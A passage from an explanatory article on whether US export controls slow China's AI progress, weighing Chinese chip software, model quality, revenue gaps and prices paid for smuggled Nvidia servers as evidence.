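The software for Chinese chips is also still poor, which both helps and hurts Huang's argument. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described it as full of bugs, badly documented and unstable, and predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. Nvidia would therefore win many customers if Washington and Beijing both let it sell, but for the same reason it isn't likely to lose them for good in a year or two.

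### What Chinese models show

Brookings cited GLM-5, DeepSeek and Alibaba as signs that the controls had limited effect, but the quality of Chinese models may be a less direct measure of that effect than it seems.

A small gap between Chinese and American models has several possible causes. Chinese researchers may have found better algorithms, as Huang says. They may have trained a model to imitate a stronger American one, a method called distillation that Sullivan and Feldman list among the ways of catching up, or they may have used smuggled or rented chips. A large gap would be just as ambiguous, since American companies might lead even without controls because they spend more. Test scores also measure how good one copy of a model is, while a shortage of chips should have its largest effect on how many copies a country can run.

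Revenue is a slightly better measure of use. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips to serve customers could explain this gap, but so could lower prices.

Chinese companies' behaviour is more direct evidence. Patel cited the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team as saying that they were held back by a lack of computing power. They may have reasons to complain in public, such as wanting Washington to loosen the controls. But Chinese buyers have paid as much as twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia servers, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei's chips were plentiful and good enough.
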